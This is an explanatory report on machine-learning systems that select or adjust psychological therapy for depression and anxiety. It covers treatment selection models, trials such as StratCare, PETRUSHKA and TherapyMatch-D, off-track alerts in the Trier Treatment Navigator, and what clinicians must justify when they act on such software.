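# Machine learning that adapts psychological therapy, and how far clinicians can understand and check it

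## What are adaptive therapy systems, and what must a clinician justify?

An adaptive therapy system is software that uses data about a patient to choose or change that patient's psychological treatment. Some systems recommend a therapy before treatment begins. Others warn a therapist that a patient is not improving, set how much contact a patient gets each week, or conduct the therapeutic conversation. Most rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

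For example, a patient with depression might start cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on thoughts and behaviour, often with exercises between sessions. Before each session, the patient fills in the PHQ-9, nine questions about the past two weeks that give a depression score from 0 to 27. The score is 17 at the first session and still 17 at the fifth. The therapist's software shows that patients who started at this level had usually dropped to about 12 by the fifth session. It recommends spending less time on solving problems and more on the patient's motivation.

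Whatever the therapist does next, the patient, the supervisor and anyone who later reviews the case will want reasons, and the software's advice alone will not be enough. The therapist should tell the patient that the score has not changed, that a program has flagged this, what the other approach would involve, and that carrying on with the current one is also possible. In NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression, therapists have at least an hour of individual supervision a week, and NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018, updated March 2024) says that supervision should start from the questionnaire scores. A supervisor will probably ask whether something else explains the lack of change (skipped exercises, an unnoticed anxiety disorder, a bereavement) and whether evidence supports the new approach. The record must also contain enough detail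 for a colleague who takes over the case, or someone investigating a complaint, to reconstruct the decision.

### The scores

Routine outcome monitoring means giving patients a questionnaire at every session and using the answers to guide treatment. Other names for it include measurement-based care and feedback-informed treatment. Most services in England used to measure symptoms only at the beginning and end of therapy. Patients who left early had no final score, and because they had tended to do less well, services overestimated their results. With scores from every session, services can use the latest one when a patient leaves early, and NHS Talking Therapies now has outcome data on 98.5% of patients who complete a course. These series of scores are also well suited to machine learning.

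Alongside the PHQ-9, patients usually complete the GAD-7, a seven-question measure of anxiety scored from 0 to 21. NHS England counts a patient as a clinical case if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7. It treats a change as reliable, meaning larger than the scale's measurement error, if it is at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. If the patient above had gone from 17 to 13 on the PHQ-9, the change would not have counted as reliable improvement.

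The scores are useful but imperfect. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of patients in US sleep centres, cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews. When compared with the more flexible type of interview, a cut-off of 10 identified 88% of people in a current depressive episode and correctly ruled out depression in 86% of those who were not. *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* (McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that some patients adjust their answers to send the therapist a message or manage the impression they make. Software that reads the total score has no information about these motives unless someone enters it.

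Researchers who compare groups of patients use a different measure, the effect size (d), which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of outcomes. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If PHQ-9 scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 6 points, an effect size of 0.3 is a difference of 1.8 points between the averages. That difference can matter a good deal across a large service, but a therapist could not recognise it in a single patient, whose score has to change by 6 points for the change to count as reliable.

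### Training, locked models and online learning

A model is a formula that turns information about a patient into a prediction. A very simple one might predict the session-five PHQ-9 score as 2 plus 0.6 times the starting score, so a patient who starts at 17 would have a predicted score of 12.2. Training means finding the numbers 2 and 0.6, which engineers call parameters. An algorithm adjusts them, using records of past patients whose session-five scores are known, until the predictions are as close as possible to the actual scores. Real models may use dozens of pieces of patient information and have far more parameters, but they work the same way.

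A model with many parameters can overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in its training records that don't hold for other patients. Developers therefore keep some records out of training and measure the model's accuracy on these test data. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, says in its digital health glossary that test data for medical products should be independent of the training data. Even a good result on independent data reflects the patients and clinics that supplied them, so predictions may be less accurate at a service with different patients, or at the same service some years later.

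Anyone checking the software needs to know whether its parameters change after release. In a locked model they stay fixed, so the same input gives the same output until someone releases a new version. In online learning, the system updates its model during use, based on the results of its earlier choices. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, divides such change into two stages. First the algorithm learns how its behaviour should change, then the update takes effect when the new version goes into use. The same patient data can produce different outputs before and after the update.

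A month after the therapist gets advice about the flat PHQ-9 line, a supervisor can enter the same scores into a locked model and see the same advice. But if the model learns online, the version that gave the advice may be gone unless someone stored a copy.

An adaptive therapy system can change its advice from session to session because the patient's scores change, even if its formula stays the same. It therefore need not contain an "adaptive" algorithm in the FDA's sense, which is one that changes with use.

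### What the systems change, and who acts

At the start of care, a treatment selection model predicts a patient's outcome under each of several treatments and recommends the one with the best predicted outcome. Services often use stepped care instead, in which many patients begin with a low-intensity treatment such as guided self-help, and those who do not respond move up to high-intensity therapy with a specially trained therapist. A model could identify, at assessment, the patients who would probably gain little from self-help. Its recommendation takes effect only when the clinician, together with the patient, acts on it.

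Once therapy is under way, these systems usually produce an off-track alert, which warns that a patient is improving less than similar patients usually do at that point. The Trier Treatment Navigator, described by McAleavey and colleagues, is used both at the start of therapy and during it. At the start, it recommends a problem-solving or a motivation-oriented strategy and estimates the risk that the patient will drop out. During therapy, it compares the patient's progress with a threshold that differs between patients and changes as treatment goes on, and it gives the therapist clinical material for patients at risk. Here too the clinician must decide what to do, because an alert shows only that progress is poor.

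Software can also adjust the type or amount of contact, for example by assigning a patient a phone call one week and an automated message the next. Systems that learn to do this use reinforcement learning: they try actions, receive a numerical score for the results, and shift towards actions that score well. The score is called the reward, and might be a weekly figure for activity and pain. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the patient's data. The system must sometimes try an option other than the one it currently rates best, to learn whether the alternative works better. In this case the software decides which contact the patient receives, even if a therapist makes the call.

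In the remaining kind of system, a language model trained on large amounts of text produces replies word by word, and the patient may read each reply seconds later. A clinician can approve a reply beforehand only if the service pauses for review. Otherwise, the clinician can only read transcripts afterwards.

The FDA places products on a spectrum from assistive AI, which gives people information for their own decisions, to autonomous AI, which acts without them. A product can move along this spectrum without many people noticing. An academic quoted in an Australian Psychological Society article on the society's practice guidelines says that some AI scribes, which write up session notes, now also suggest next steps for the client. She worries that clinicians will start to rely on these suggestions instead of their own judgement. A scribe that makes such suggestions has become an adaptive therapy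 system, even if the service bought it to write notes.

### Three meanings of transparency

Clinicians who ask for a transparent system may want to know whose records the developers trained it on, what outcome it predicts and how accurate it was on test data. Developers can set this out in a model card, a structured summary of a model's technical characteristics, test results and intended use. Onah and Gwar (2025), in *From Clinical Judgment to Machine Learning*, urge clinicians to find out which populations the data include and leave out. They note that researchers developed and validated CBT mainly with White, well-educated, heterosexual people, so a model trained on such data may serve other patients poorly. This kind of information helps a service decide whether to use the software, but it is the same for every patient, so it cannot explain why the software flagged a particular one.

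That question is about one output, and a common way to answer it is feature attribution, which divides a prediction into the contributions of each piece of patient information. Suppose the average predicted score at session five is 10 and this patient's is 12. The attribution might show that a high starting score added 3 points and a recent onset subtracted 1. This describes how the model calculated the prediction, but doesn't prove that recent onset helps anyone recover.

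Detecting that an output is wrong is a separate ability, because it takes evidence from outside the model. NHS England warns that many people with social anxiety disorder avoid feared situations so thoroughly that they score below the threshold on the GAD-7. A model that relied on that score would rate them as needing little help, and the low score would be a perfectly accurate explanation for that rating. The therapist catches the mistake by asking what the patient has stopped doing. A similar problem arises in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), where intrusive memories may become rarer only because the patient is avoiding more reminders.

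So a clinician can miss an error despite having a faithful explanation, or find one without knowing how the model works. Some faults can't be detected from a single patient's case. If a model has started to predict slightly better outcomes for everyone than they actually have, only comparing many predictions with many outcomes will show it.

### What the clinician answers for

Under the Australian Psychological Society's guidelines, psychologists are fully responsible for every aspect of their service, including whatever the technology produces. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists human accountability and critical evaluation of AI output among its six principles, though its guidance is not policy of the American Psychological Association. Regulators impose further requirements where software counts as a medical device. A clinician in a therapy service exercises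 this responsibility through a few decisions.

The first decision is which treatment to offer. In NHS Talking Therapies, this depends on the main problem that clinician and patient agree on, the recommendations of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) for that problem, and the patient's goals and preferences. NICE recommends several high-intensity therapies for depression, so a model has alternatives to rank. The choice is narrower for anxiety disorders, for which NICE recommends only CBT, and for PTSD, for which it recommends either trauma-focused CBT or eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a therapy that works on traumatic memories. NHS England notes that when treatments are similarly effective on average, patients who receive the one they prefer tend to do better. A therapist would have a weak case for overriding a patient's clear preference because a model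 predicts a one-point difference.

To give informed consent, a patient must know the options and be free to choose between them. If software shaped those options, the patient probably can't weigh them properly without being told so and having some idea of what data it used and how reliable it is. The clinician also needs to revisit consent given at the first session when the system's role grows, for example from displaying scores to recommending a different therapy.

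A clinician who departs from guidelines needs a reason that would justify the decision without the software. One purpose of supervision in NHS Talking Therapies is to keep treatment close to the protocols that worked in clinical trials. Some software recommendations would conflict with NHS England's rules. For example, a program might advise discharging a patient who has not responded to guided self-help because its model predicts little further benefit, but NHS England wants such patients to receive at least one full dose of high-intensity treatment if they are still unwell. NHS England also tells clinicians not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk of suicide, so a program that displays these categories gives therapists information they have been told not to use. Of the people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services, four in five had been rated low risk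 at their most recent contact.

The clinician must still decide whether to follow or overrule the software, and give reasons either way. A therapist who changes approach at session five should be able to point to something besides the alert, such as the flat scores, the patient's own account or the supervisor's view. One who keeps the same approach should be able to explain why this patient is likely to differ from the past patients whose data the prediction is based on, and say when they will review the decision. People disagree about whether such reasons can be good enough when the clinician does not understand how the model reached its output.

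All this assumes that the clinician makes each treatment decision. When software allocates the phone calls or writes the replies, dozens of small treatment decisions are made without the clinician. The clinician then has to justify the decision to use this system for this patient, the limits set on what it may do, and how soon a person would notice if it went wrong.

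## How does a system predict which therapy will suit a patient?

Trials that compare the main talking therapies for depression usually find little difference between their average results. But the averages could be similar even if half of all patients did much better with one therapy and the other half did much better with another. Researchers build treatment selection models to predict, before therapy begins, which therapy will suit a new patient better.

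The research in England has concentrated on CBT and person-centred counselling, a non-directive therapy in which the counsellor helps patients explore and make sense of their feelings. NHS Talking Therapies offers both for depression. Patients and assessors usually choose between them by talking it over, and waiting times often affect the choice.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

To build such a model, researchers gather the records of past patients who received either CBT or counselling. Each record must contain the outcome and facts known before treatment, such as employment and questionnaire scores. They fit one formula to the CBT patients and another to the counselling patients. When a new patient arrives, the software puts the patient's details through both formulas and subtracts one prediction from the other. Researchers call the result the Personalized Advantage Index.

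Here is an example with invented numbers. The CBT formula predicts a final PHQ-9 score of 0.5 plus half the starting score, plus 4 points if the patient has a disability. The counselling formula predicts 2 plus half the starting score, plus 1.5 points if the depression began within the past year. For a patient who starts at 17, has no disability and became depressed six months ago, the formulas predict 9 with CBT and 12 with counselling. Lower scores are better, so the model recommends CBT, with an advantage of 3 points. For a patient who also starts at 17 but has a disability and has been depressed for years, the formulas predict 13 with CBT and 10.5 with counselling, so the model recommends counselling.

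Half the starting score appears in both formulas, so it cancels out in the subtraction. In this example, starting severity is prognostic, meaning it helps predict how a patient will do whatever the therapy. Disability and recent onset are prescriptive, because they change the gap between the two therapies. A model can predict outcomes fairly well from prognostic information and still be useless for choosing a treatment.

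The 3-point advantage may be too small for a clinician to rely on if each prediction typically misses by 5 points. An error of that size is realistic. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Schefft, Stuke and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical error of 0.91 standard deviations, which would be about 5.5 points if scores had a standard deviation of 6. Predicting the average outcome for every patient gives an error of 1 standard deviation, so using patient information reduced the error by less than a tenth.

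With an error of 5 points, about two-thirds of patients like the first one would finish between 4 and 14 after CBT and between 7 and 17 after counselling, so the ranges overlap a good deal. If the errors in the two predictions are unrelated, the typical error in the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, more than twice the predicted advantage. Assuming that errors follow a normal curve, CBT would then be the better choice for about 66 in 100 such patients. The two errors are probably somewhat correlated, since losing a job could worsen the outcome of either therapy. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to about 73 in 100. Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because no patient receives both therapies from the same starting point.

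A service manager could still find the recommendation useful. If the model is right on average, sending 100 such patients to CBT instead of counselling lowers their mean final score by 3 points, a medium effect. But a patient who much prefers counselling might reasonably decline CBT if the odds that it would work better for them are two or three to one.

### Why the choice of past patients matters

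All of this assumes that the average difference is correct, but it may be wrong in routine records because people had reasons for choosing one therapy over the other. Suppose assessors suggest CBT to employed patients only if the patients seem keen to do exercises between sessions, and nobody records how keen they are. Keen patients may do well in any therapy. A model trained on these records would predict that employed people do especially well with CBT, and would recommend it even to those who don't intend to do the exercises.

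Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records. One method, propensity score matching, pairs patients who had about the same chance of receiving a given treatment, judging by their recorded details. If nobody recorded how keen patients were, matching can't balance the groups for keenness, but randomisation can, because chance decides who receives which therapy and keen patients end up in both groups. Each participant still receives only one treatment, so a trial can show the average advantage for patients with a certain profile but not the advantage for any one person.

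Most trials have enough patients to compare the average outcomes of two therapies, but too few to establish how a dozen patient characteristics alter that comparison. A model built from so few patients is likely to overfit, so researchers need to test it on new patients. *Cross-trial prediction in psychotherapy*, a study of models for choosing between CBT and interpersonal therapy, notes that researchers have rarely tested the Personalized Advantage Index this way.

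Researchers test the model indirectly because nobody can observe the true advantage for any patient. They apply it to people who have already finished therapy, then compare those who happened to receive the therapy it would have recommended with those who received the other one.

### The Sheffield models

*Targeted Prescription of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Versus Person-Centered Counseling for Depression* (Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne, 2020) used the records of 1,435 patients at one service in the north of England, of whom 1,104 had received CBT and 331 counselling. Patients counted as improved if they showed reliable improvement on the PHQ-9 and finished below the cut-off of 10. By this measure, 39.3% improved with CBT and 43.2% with counselling, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

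The researchers set aside 350 patients for testing, 175 from each therapy, with the two groups matched on their recorded characteristics. They trained the model on the other 1,085. The model predicts the probability of improvement with each therapy instead of a final score, but the subtraction works the same way. They counted a therapy as indicated only when the difference between the two probabilities was more than one standard deviation from the average. By this rule, 238 of the 350 test patients (68%) had no indicated therapy.

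That left 112 patients. Of the 64 matched patients, who had received the indicated therapy, 62.5% improved, compared with 41.7% of the 48 who had received the other one. The paper describes the matched patients as two times more likely to improve, but this comes from an odds ratio of 2.33, which compares odds rather than probabilities. The matched patients were 1.5 times as likely to improve. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.09 to 5.02, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

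The gain for a whole service would be smaller than these percentages suggest. Clinicians and patients had already chosen the indicated therapy in 57% of the 112 cases, and 54% of all 112 patients improved. If all of them had received the indicated therapy and 62.5% had improved, the gain would have been about 9 percentage points in this group and 3 points across all 350 test patients. This estimate assumes that the therapy caused the difference, rather than some unrecorded factor that influenced which therapy patients received.

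The model was also not very accurate. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen patient who improves than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The formulas for the two therapies scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on the test patients. The researchers also tried a random forest, a more flexible method that averages the results of many decision trees. Its AUC was about 0.29 lower on the test patients than on the training patients, which clearly indicates overfitting.

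Among the model's predictors, disability, living in a deprived area and belonging to a minority ethnic group tended to go with worse results in CBT, and the first two also with better results in counselling. Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne suggest that CBT may need adapting for some of these patients. Even if the model's predictions are accurate, a service that used them to steer such patients towards counselling might improve their results without correcting the fault in its CBT.

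A later study, *Applying precision methods to treatment selection for moderate/severe depression* (Moggia, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), dealt with the problem of non-random treatment choices by training on a randomised trial. It used data from 255 patients who had completed treatment in PRaCTICED, a trial that randomly assigned 510 patients in Sheffield to CBT or person-centred experiential therapy, a form of the same counselling. One of the study's two models drew on 129 possible predictors, including answers to individual questions about resilience, guilt and relationships. A year after randomisation, patients who had received the therapy this model recommended were much less depressed than those who had received the other (d = 0.85). But the researchers calculated this figure from the same patients whose outcomes had guided the choice of predictors, so it is probably too high. They could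 not test the model on patients in routine care, because NHS services don't collect most of the information it needs.

The other model uses only what NHS Talking Therapies already records, such as gender, employment, starting PHQ-9 score and difficulty with work and social life. Moggia and colleagues tested it on 255 other patients from the same service. Those who had received the recommended therapy did slightly better (d = 0.21), though the confidence interval just reached zero. For the 168 patients with a predicted advantage of at least 1.53 PHQ-9 points, the effect was 0.38 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.64). If scores have a standard deviation of 6, these effects equal 1.3 and 2.3 points on the PHQ-9.

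This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers trained the model on randomised patients, but the test patients had received therapy in the usual way, so unrecorded differences could have affected the comparison. Also, 67% of the patients who had received the recommended therapy had CBT, compared with 44% of the others. If CBT worked better for everyone at this service, the model would look useful even if it couldn't match patients to the right therapy. This imbalance may not have mattered much, since PRaCTICED found the two therapies about equally effective at six months, although CBT was ahead at a year.

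The 168 patients sometimes described as strongly matched are so only in comparison with the rest. If the prediction errors were 5 points, as in the earlier example, and uncorrelated, a predicted advantage of 1.53 points would correctly identify the better therapy for about 59 patients in 100.

### Predicting who improves is not the same as choosing a treatment

*Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* (2025) directly tests whether a model's predictions are specific to one treatment. The researchers followed 776 people starting a clinician-guided internet CBT programme and 107 starting antidepressants. They trained a model on the internet CBT patients, using 27 predictors, to predict the change in depression over four weeks. Starting severity and the patient's expectations of treatment were among the most important predictors.

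The model accounted for 18.8% of the variation in outcomes among internet CBT patients it had not been trained on, and for 17.9% among patients taking antidepressants. Its predictions should have been much worse for the antidepressant patients if it had learned something particular to internet CBT, so most of what it had learned was prognostic.

Some patients in each group were also receiving the other kind of treatment, which may have made the comparison less clear. When the researchers retrained the model on 181 people who had received only internet CBT, it accounted for 19.3% of the variation with that treatment and 10.8% among 71 people who had taken only antidepressants. This hints that the model is somewhat specific to internet CBT, but 71 people is a small group, and the researchers recruited the two groups differently, the internet CBT patients through an Irish charity and an NHS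 clinic and the antidepressant patients through advertisements around the world.

Trinity College Dublin's *Machine learning could help predict how people with depression respond to treatment* (2026), a press statement about this work, claims that the model could help clinicians predict who is more likely to improve with digital CBT than with medication. The results don't support a claim this strong. To make that prediction, a clinician would need a second formula that predicts outcomes on antidepressants, and evidence that acting on the difference between the two predictions helps patients.

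Schefft and colleagues show that even a sensible ranking of patients can lead to a bad decision. They pooled data on 1,589 people from five randomised trials that compared internet CBT with a control condition, in most cases usual care while waiting for access to the programme. They trained a model on two of the trials to predict how much each person would gain from internet CBT, then tested it on the other three. Of the 12 patient characteristics they tried, only starting severity reliably predicted who would gain more. Each additional point on the starting PHQ-9 score added 0.16 points to the predicted benefit, so the predicted benefit was 1.6 points larger for a patient who started at 20 than for one who started at 10.

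In all three test trials, patients with higher predicted benefit tended to benefit more, though the estimates were very imprecise. The researchers calculated that withholding internet CBT from the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted benefit would have led to worse average outcomes than giving it to everyone. Predicted benefits ranged from 0 to 4.5 points, so hardly anyone stood to gain by going without it. When a patient is in the lowest quarter, the clinician should therefore ask what the alternative is. The ranking might help if the alternative is a different effective therapy, but if it is no treatment, the patient should usually have internet CBT.

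Research on antidepressants has similar gaps. He and colleagues (2026) reviewed machine learning studies of antidepressant choice and found only one that could directly rank treatments for an individual patient. Many studies did not properly separate prognostic from prescriptive information, and hardly any reported calibration, such as whether 60% of patients with a predicted 60% chance of recovery do recover. Larger datasets may help. *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection* (Driessen, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to pool individual patients' data from many studies and build a model that chooses among five treatments for depression.

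### What happens when clinicians receive a recommendation

The studies so far used data from past treatments. To find out whether recommendations help, researchers have to give them to some clinicians and not to others.

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (2022) tested StratCare, a machine learning program that recommends starting each patient on either low-intensity guided self-help or high-intensity therapy. The trial included 30 clinicians and 951 patients in four English services. All the clinicians used the same assessment interview. Fifteen also received StratCare's recommendations, while the other 15 followed the usual stepped care. In the StratCare group, 52.3% of patients improved reliably and finished below the clinical cut-off for depression, compared with 45.1% under stepped care, or roughly one additional improved patient for every 14 treated. StratCare cost an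 extra £104.50 per patient, or about £1,450 for each additional improved patient.

So a service that gives its clinicians these recommendations, and can supply the recommended treatment, may well get better results. It is much less clear that the model causes the improvement, because 56.9% of patients in the StratCare group had high-intensity therapy, compared with 29.1% in the stepped care group. A service that offered high-intensity therapy to twice as many people without a model might have done just as well.

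*A pilot cluster randomised controlled trial of psychological treatment selection for depression* (Gonzalez Salas Duhne, Delgadillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a further analysis of the trial. In the StratCare group, less complex patients did better when they received the low-intensity treatment the model recommended, but complex patients did not do better when they received the recommended high-intensity therapy. Whether patients received the recommended treatment was not randomised, so these comparisons could mislead in the same way as routine records. Still, they give little support to the idea that StratCare worked by directing intensive therapy to those who would gain most from it.

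A larger trial is under way. According to TrialX's *StratCare Trial 2*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, researchers plan to recruit 1,252 patients from 16 services and compare their PHQ-9 scores after 12 months. They are randomising whole teams, partly so that clinicians in the comparison group do not learn how the software makes its recommendations. Clinicians in both groups enter the same information into the software, but only one group sees a recommendation. The patient and clinician can decline it, and their reason is recorded. The trial should show whether the benefit lasts and how often people disagree with the software. However, the comparison group again receives stepped care, so if StratCare patients do better, the reason could again be that they received more high-intensity therapy.

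The same difficulty comes up in the best-known trial of personalised antidepressant choice, which Andrea Cipriani of the University of Oxford and colleagues published in *JAMA* in March 2026. They tested PETRUSHKA, a web tool that *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes in detail. Its developers trained several prediction models on data from clinical trials and electronic health records. The tool ranks antidepressants by how well each is likely to work for the patient and how well the patient is likely to tolerate it, then adjusts the ranking for the side effects the patient most wants to avoid. Doctor and patient use the list to choose a drug.

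The trial included 520 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* reports that 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant by eight weeks, compared with 27% in usual care. Fewer stopped because of side effects (9% against 16%). Depression scores did not differ at eight weeks, but at 24 weeks they averaged 7.1 on the PHQ-9 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 in usual care.

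The result for continuing treatment is more convincing than the result for symptoms. Patients knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug, which may have influenced their answers. Psychiatric News reported in *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) that assessors who did not know this found no significant difference in symptoms at either point. Much of the symptom data was also missing. The tool made less difference in Canada, where psychiatrists prescribed the drugs, than in primary care in Brazil and the UK.

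PETRUSHKA changed at least three things at once: the prediction, the conversation about side effects, and the overall mix of drugs. Doctors in the usual care group prescribed sertraline to 52% of patients, while those using the tool mostly prescribed mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. If patients generally find these three drugs easier to stay on, a one-page guideline recommending them might have achieved part of the benefit. Cipriani told HCPLive that the trial can't separate better matching from the effect of asking patients what they want. In another interview with HCPLive (2026), he warned against automatically trusting such tools for people not represented in the data used to build them.

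TherapyMatch-D, a pilot trial of the 2020 Sheffield model, avoids some of these complications. The model recommends either CBT or counselling, which are both high-intensity therapies, so its recommendation should not change how much treatment a patient gets. Gonzalez Salas Duhne and colleagues are randomising 6 to 10 NHS Talking Therapies sites. Clinicians at every site enter patients' details into the software. At half the sites, the software recommends a therapy for the roughly 30% of patients with a large enough predicted difference between the two therapies, and the main analysis compares these patients with their counterparts at the other sites. The researchers are also interviewing some patients and clinicians.

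No outcomes are available yet. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *TherapyMatch-D* (2023), recruitment closed on 31 May 2026, the researchers have cut the target from 432 patients to 376, and the study is due to finish in February 2028. Its results are unlikely to be decisive, because the main analysis will include about 60 patients in each group and many patients at the comparison sites will receive the indicated therapy anyway. If the 2020 figures hold and everyone follows the recommendations, about 62% of one group and 54% of the other should improve, a difference of about five people that chance could easily produce or erase. The researchers describe the trial as a pilot and plan no formal test of whether the model works.

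Even a clear difference would not prove that the model chose well, because patients and clinicians at the TherapyMatch-D sites will know that a program picked the therapy for each patient. Knowing this could raise their confidence in the therapy whether or not the program is right. The researchers ask patients how confident they are that the treatment will work, which will help to detect such an effect. To isolate the model's contribution, a trial would need to give every patient a recommendation that looks the same, with half coming from the model and half from a simple rule that assigns the same number of people to each therapy.

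## How does a system warn a therapist that treatment should change?

A treatment selection model uses what the clinician knows before therapy begins. After a few sessions there is better evidence, which is whether the patient has started to improve, but therapists often miss it. Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial*, cite estimates that 30% to 60% of patients show no significant improvement after psychological treatment and that 5% to 10% get worse. They add that therapists tend to be too optimistic about their patients' progress and are especially poor at predicting bad outcomes. An off-track alert is meant to identify patients who are not improving or are getting worse while there is still time to change their treatment.

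### The expected recovery curve

To judge whether a patient is behind, the software needs an estimate of the patient's expected progress. *Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017) describes how the University of Trier's outpatient clinic in Germany makes this estimate. The software looks up past patients who had similar questionnaire scores at intake and checks how their symptoms changed. Avalanche forecasters use a similar method when they look up past days with similar conditions and check what happened next.

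The software measures the similarity between two patients as a distance. If a past patient differs from the new one by 3 points on a depression scale and 4 points on a scale of relationship problems, the distance between them is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Developers usually convert the scales to common units first, so that the one with the widest range doesn't have too much effect on the distance. The software then picks out the closest past patients, known as nearest neighbours, and fits a curve to their scores from session to session, which serves as the new patient's expected recovery curve.

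Even patients who eventually do well have scores that scatter around such a curve, so a score slightly above it means little. From the fifth session, the software therefore draws a second line above the curve, at the edge of a 90% confidence range. It recalculates this line after every session to reflect the patient's progress so far. A score above the line triggers an alert.

Suppose a patient scores 17 on the PHQ-9 at both the first and fifth sessions. If the patient's nearest neighbours averaged 12 by the fifth session and nine in ten of them scored 16 or less, the boundary is 16 and the patient's score triggers an alert. If the neighbours had varied more, so that nine in ten scored 18 or less, a score of 17 would not trigger an alert, even though the patient is just as far behind the average. A therapist therefore shouldn't assume that an unchanged score is fine because there was no alert.

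A boundary that adapts to each patient may still be better than one boundary for everyone. McAleavey and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which an alarm that updated for each patient predicted treatment failure earlier than a single rule for all patients, but the researchers tested it only on records of completed treatments.

Alerts are common, partly because the software repeats the comparison at every session. The Trier protocol cites one earlier study in which about 49% of patients had at least one alert within eight sessions, and another in which 56% went off track.

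### From the alert to a change in treatment

The alert shows that a patient is behind but not why, so Trier patients fill in two further questionnaires every five sessions. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software converts the answers into signals for five areas: suicidality and other crises, motivation and goals, the therapeutic alliance (how well patient and therapist work together), social support and life events, and the patient's ability to manage emotions. An orange signal means the answers have passed a cut-off. Clicking on it opens worksheets, video examples and instructions for exploring the problem. Therapists can also practise by responding to videos in which actors play patients in difficult situations.

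An orange signal marks a possible problem, and the therapist has to find out whether the patient really has it. If only the motivation signal is orange, the therapist might spend the next session on what the patient wants from therapy instead of setting another exercise. An orange signal for the alliance is a reason to ask how the patient finds the sessions and whether something has gone wrong between patient and therapist. A recent bereavement might explain both the flat scores and an orange signal for life events, in which case the patient may need more time with the same treatment. If there is a signal for suicidality, the therapist needs to discuss safety with the patient before anything else.

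### What one alert tells the therapist

Suppose 1,000 patients start therapy, and 300 of them will not improve if their treatment stays the same. An alert system has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning it flags 70% of those 300. Its specificity is also 70%, meaning it leaves 70% of the other 700 unflagged.

| | Will not improve | Will improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| No alert | 90 | 490 | 580 |

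Half of the 420 alerts are wrong, and the system misses 90 of the 300 patients who do not improve. A patient's chance of not improving is 30% before the system checks them, 50% if it gives an alert, and 16% if it does not, which is still hardly reassuring.

An even chance justifies asking the patient some questions, checking whether they are doing the exercises and taking the case to supervision, but on its own it is weak grounds for abandoning the therapy. A needless conversation about motivation takes ten minutes, whereas switching a patient who was about to improve could delay that improvement by months.

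The therapist also has information that the software lacks. With these figures, an alert multiplies the odds of not improving by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the therapist already put the chance of not improving at 60%, because the patient keeps cancelling and seems to have lost faith in the treatment, the alert raises it to 78%. If the therapist put it at 10%, because the scores went up during a week of exams that are now over, the alert raises it only to 21%. This calculation works only if the therapist's reasons are separate from the data behind the alert. A therapist who was already worried because of the flat PHQ-9 line would count the same evidence twice.

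How often an alert is right also depends on how common the problem is. If half of all patients would fail to improve, the same system would produce 500 alerts, of which 350 would be right. If it tried to predict which patients will get worse, and 10% do, it would produce 340 alerts, of which only 70 would be right. A service therefore cannot judge how far to trust an alert from a supplier's quoted 70% sensitivity and specificity alone. Moving the boundary for an alert reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower boundary might raise sensitivity to 85% and reduce specificity to 50%. If 30% of patients would fail to improve, the system would then miss 45 of them instead of 90, but it would wrongly flag 350 patients instead of 210.

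All these figures assume that treatment stays the same. When an alert leads to a change that helps the patient improve, the prediction turns out wrong. This is a problem if developers later retrain the model on patients whose treatment it influenced.

### The Trier Treatment Navigator

Besides alerts and support tools, the Trier Treatment Navigator gives advice before treatment starts. New patients provide personal details and answer questionnaires about their symptoms, relationships, suicidality, substance use and expectations of therapy. The therapist receives an overview of likely problem areas and an estimate of the patient's risk of dropping out, shown next to the clinic's average. The software bases this estimate on how impaired the patient is at the start, how they get on with others, their personality traits and what they expect from treatment.

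It then recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions: solving problems, working on motivation, or a mixture of the two. For the trial described below, the researchers built the prediction models from the records of 1,234 past patients, including the therapists' own reports of which strategy they had used. For each strategy, the software finds the most similar patients who received it and calculates how much they improved, as an effect size. If the effect sizes were 0.9 for problem-solving, 1.2 for motivation and 1.0 for the mixture, it would recommend working on motivation, though its lead over the mixture would be small. The therapist sees all three results on a graph and can overrule the recommendation. In *From Theory to Practice*, Lutz, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) tell trainees to treat the advice as a set of probabilities and weigh it case by case.

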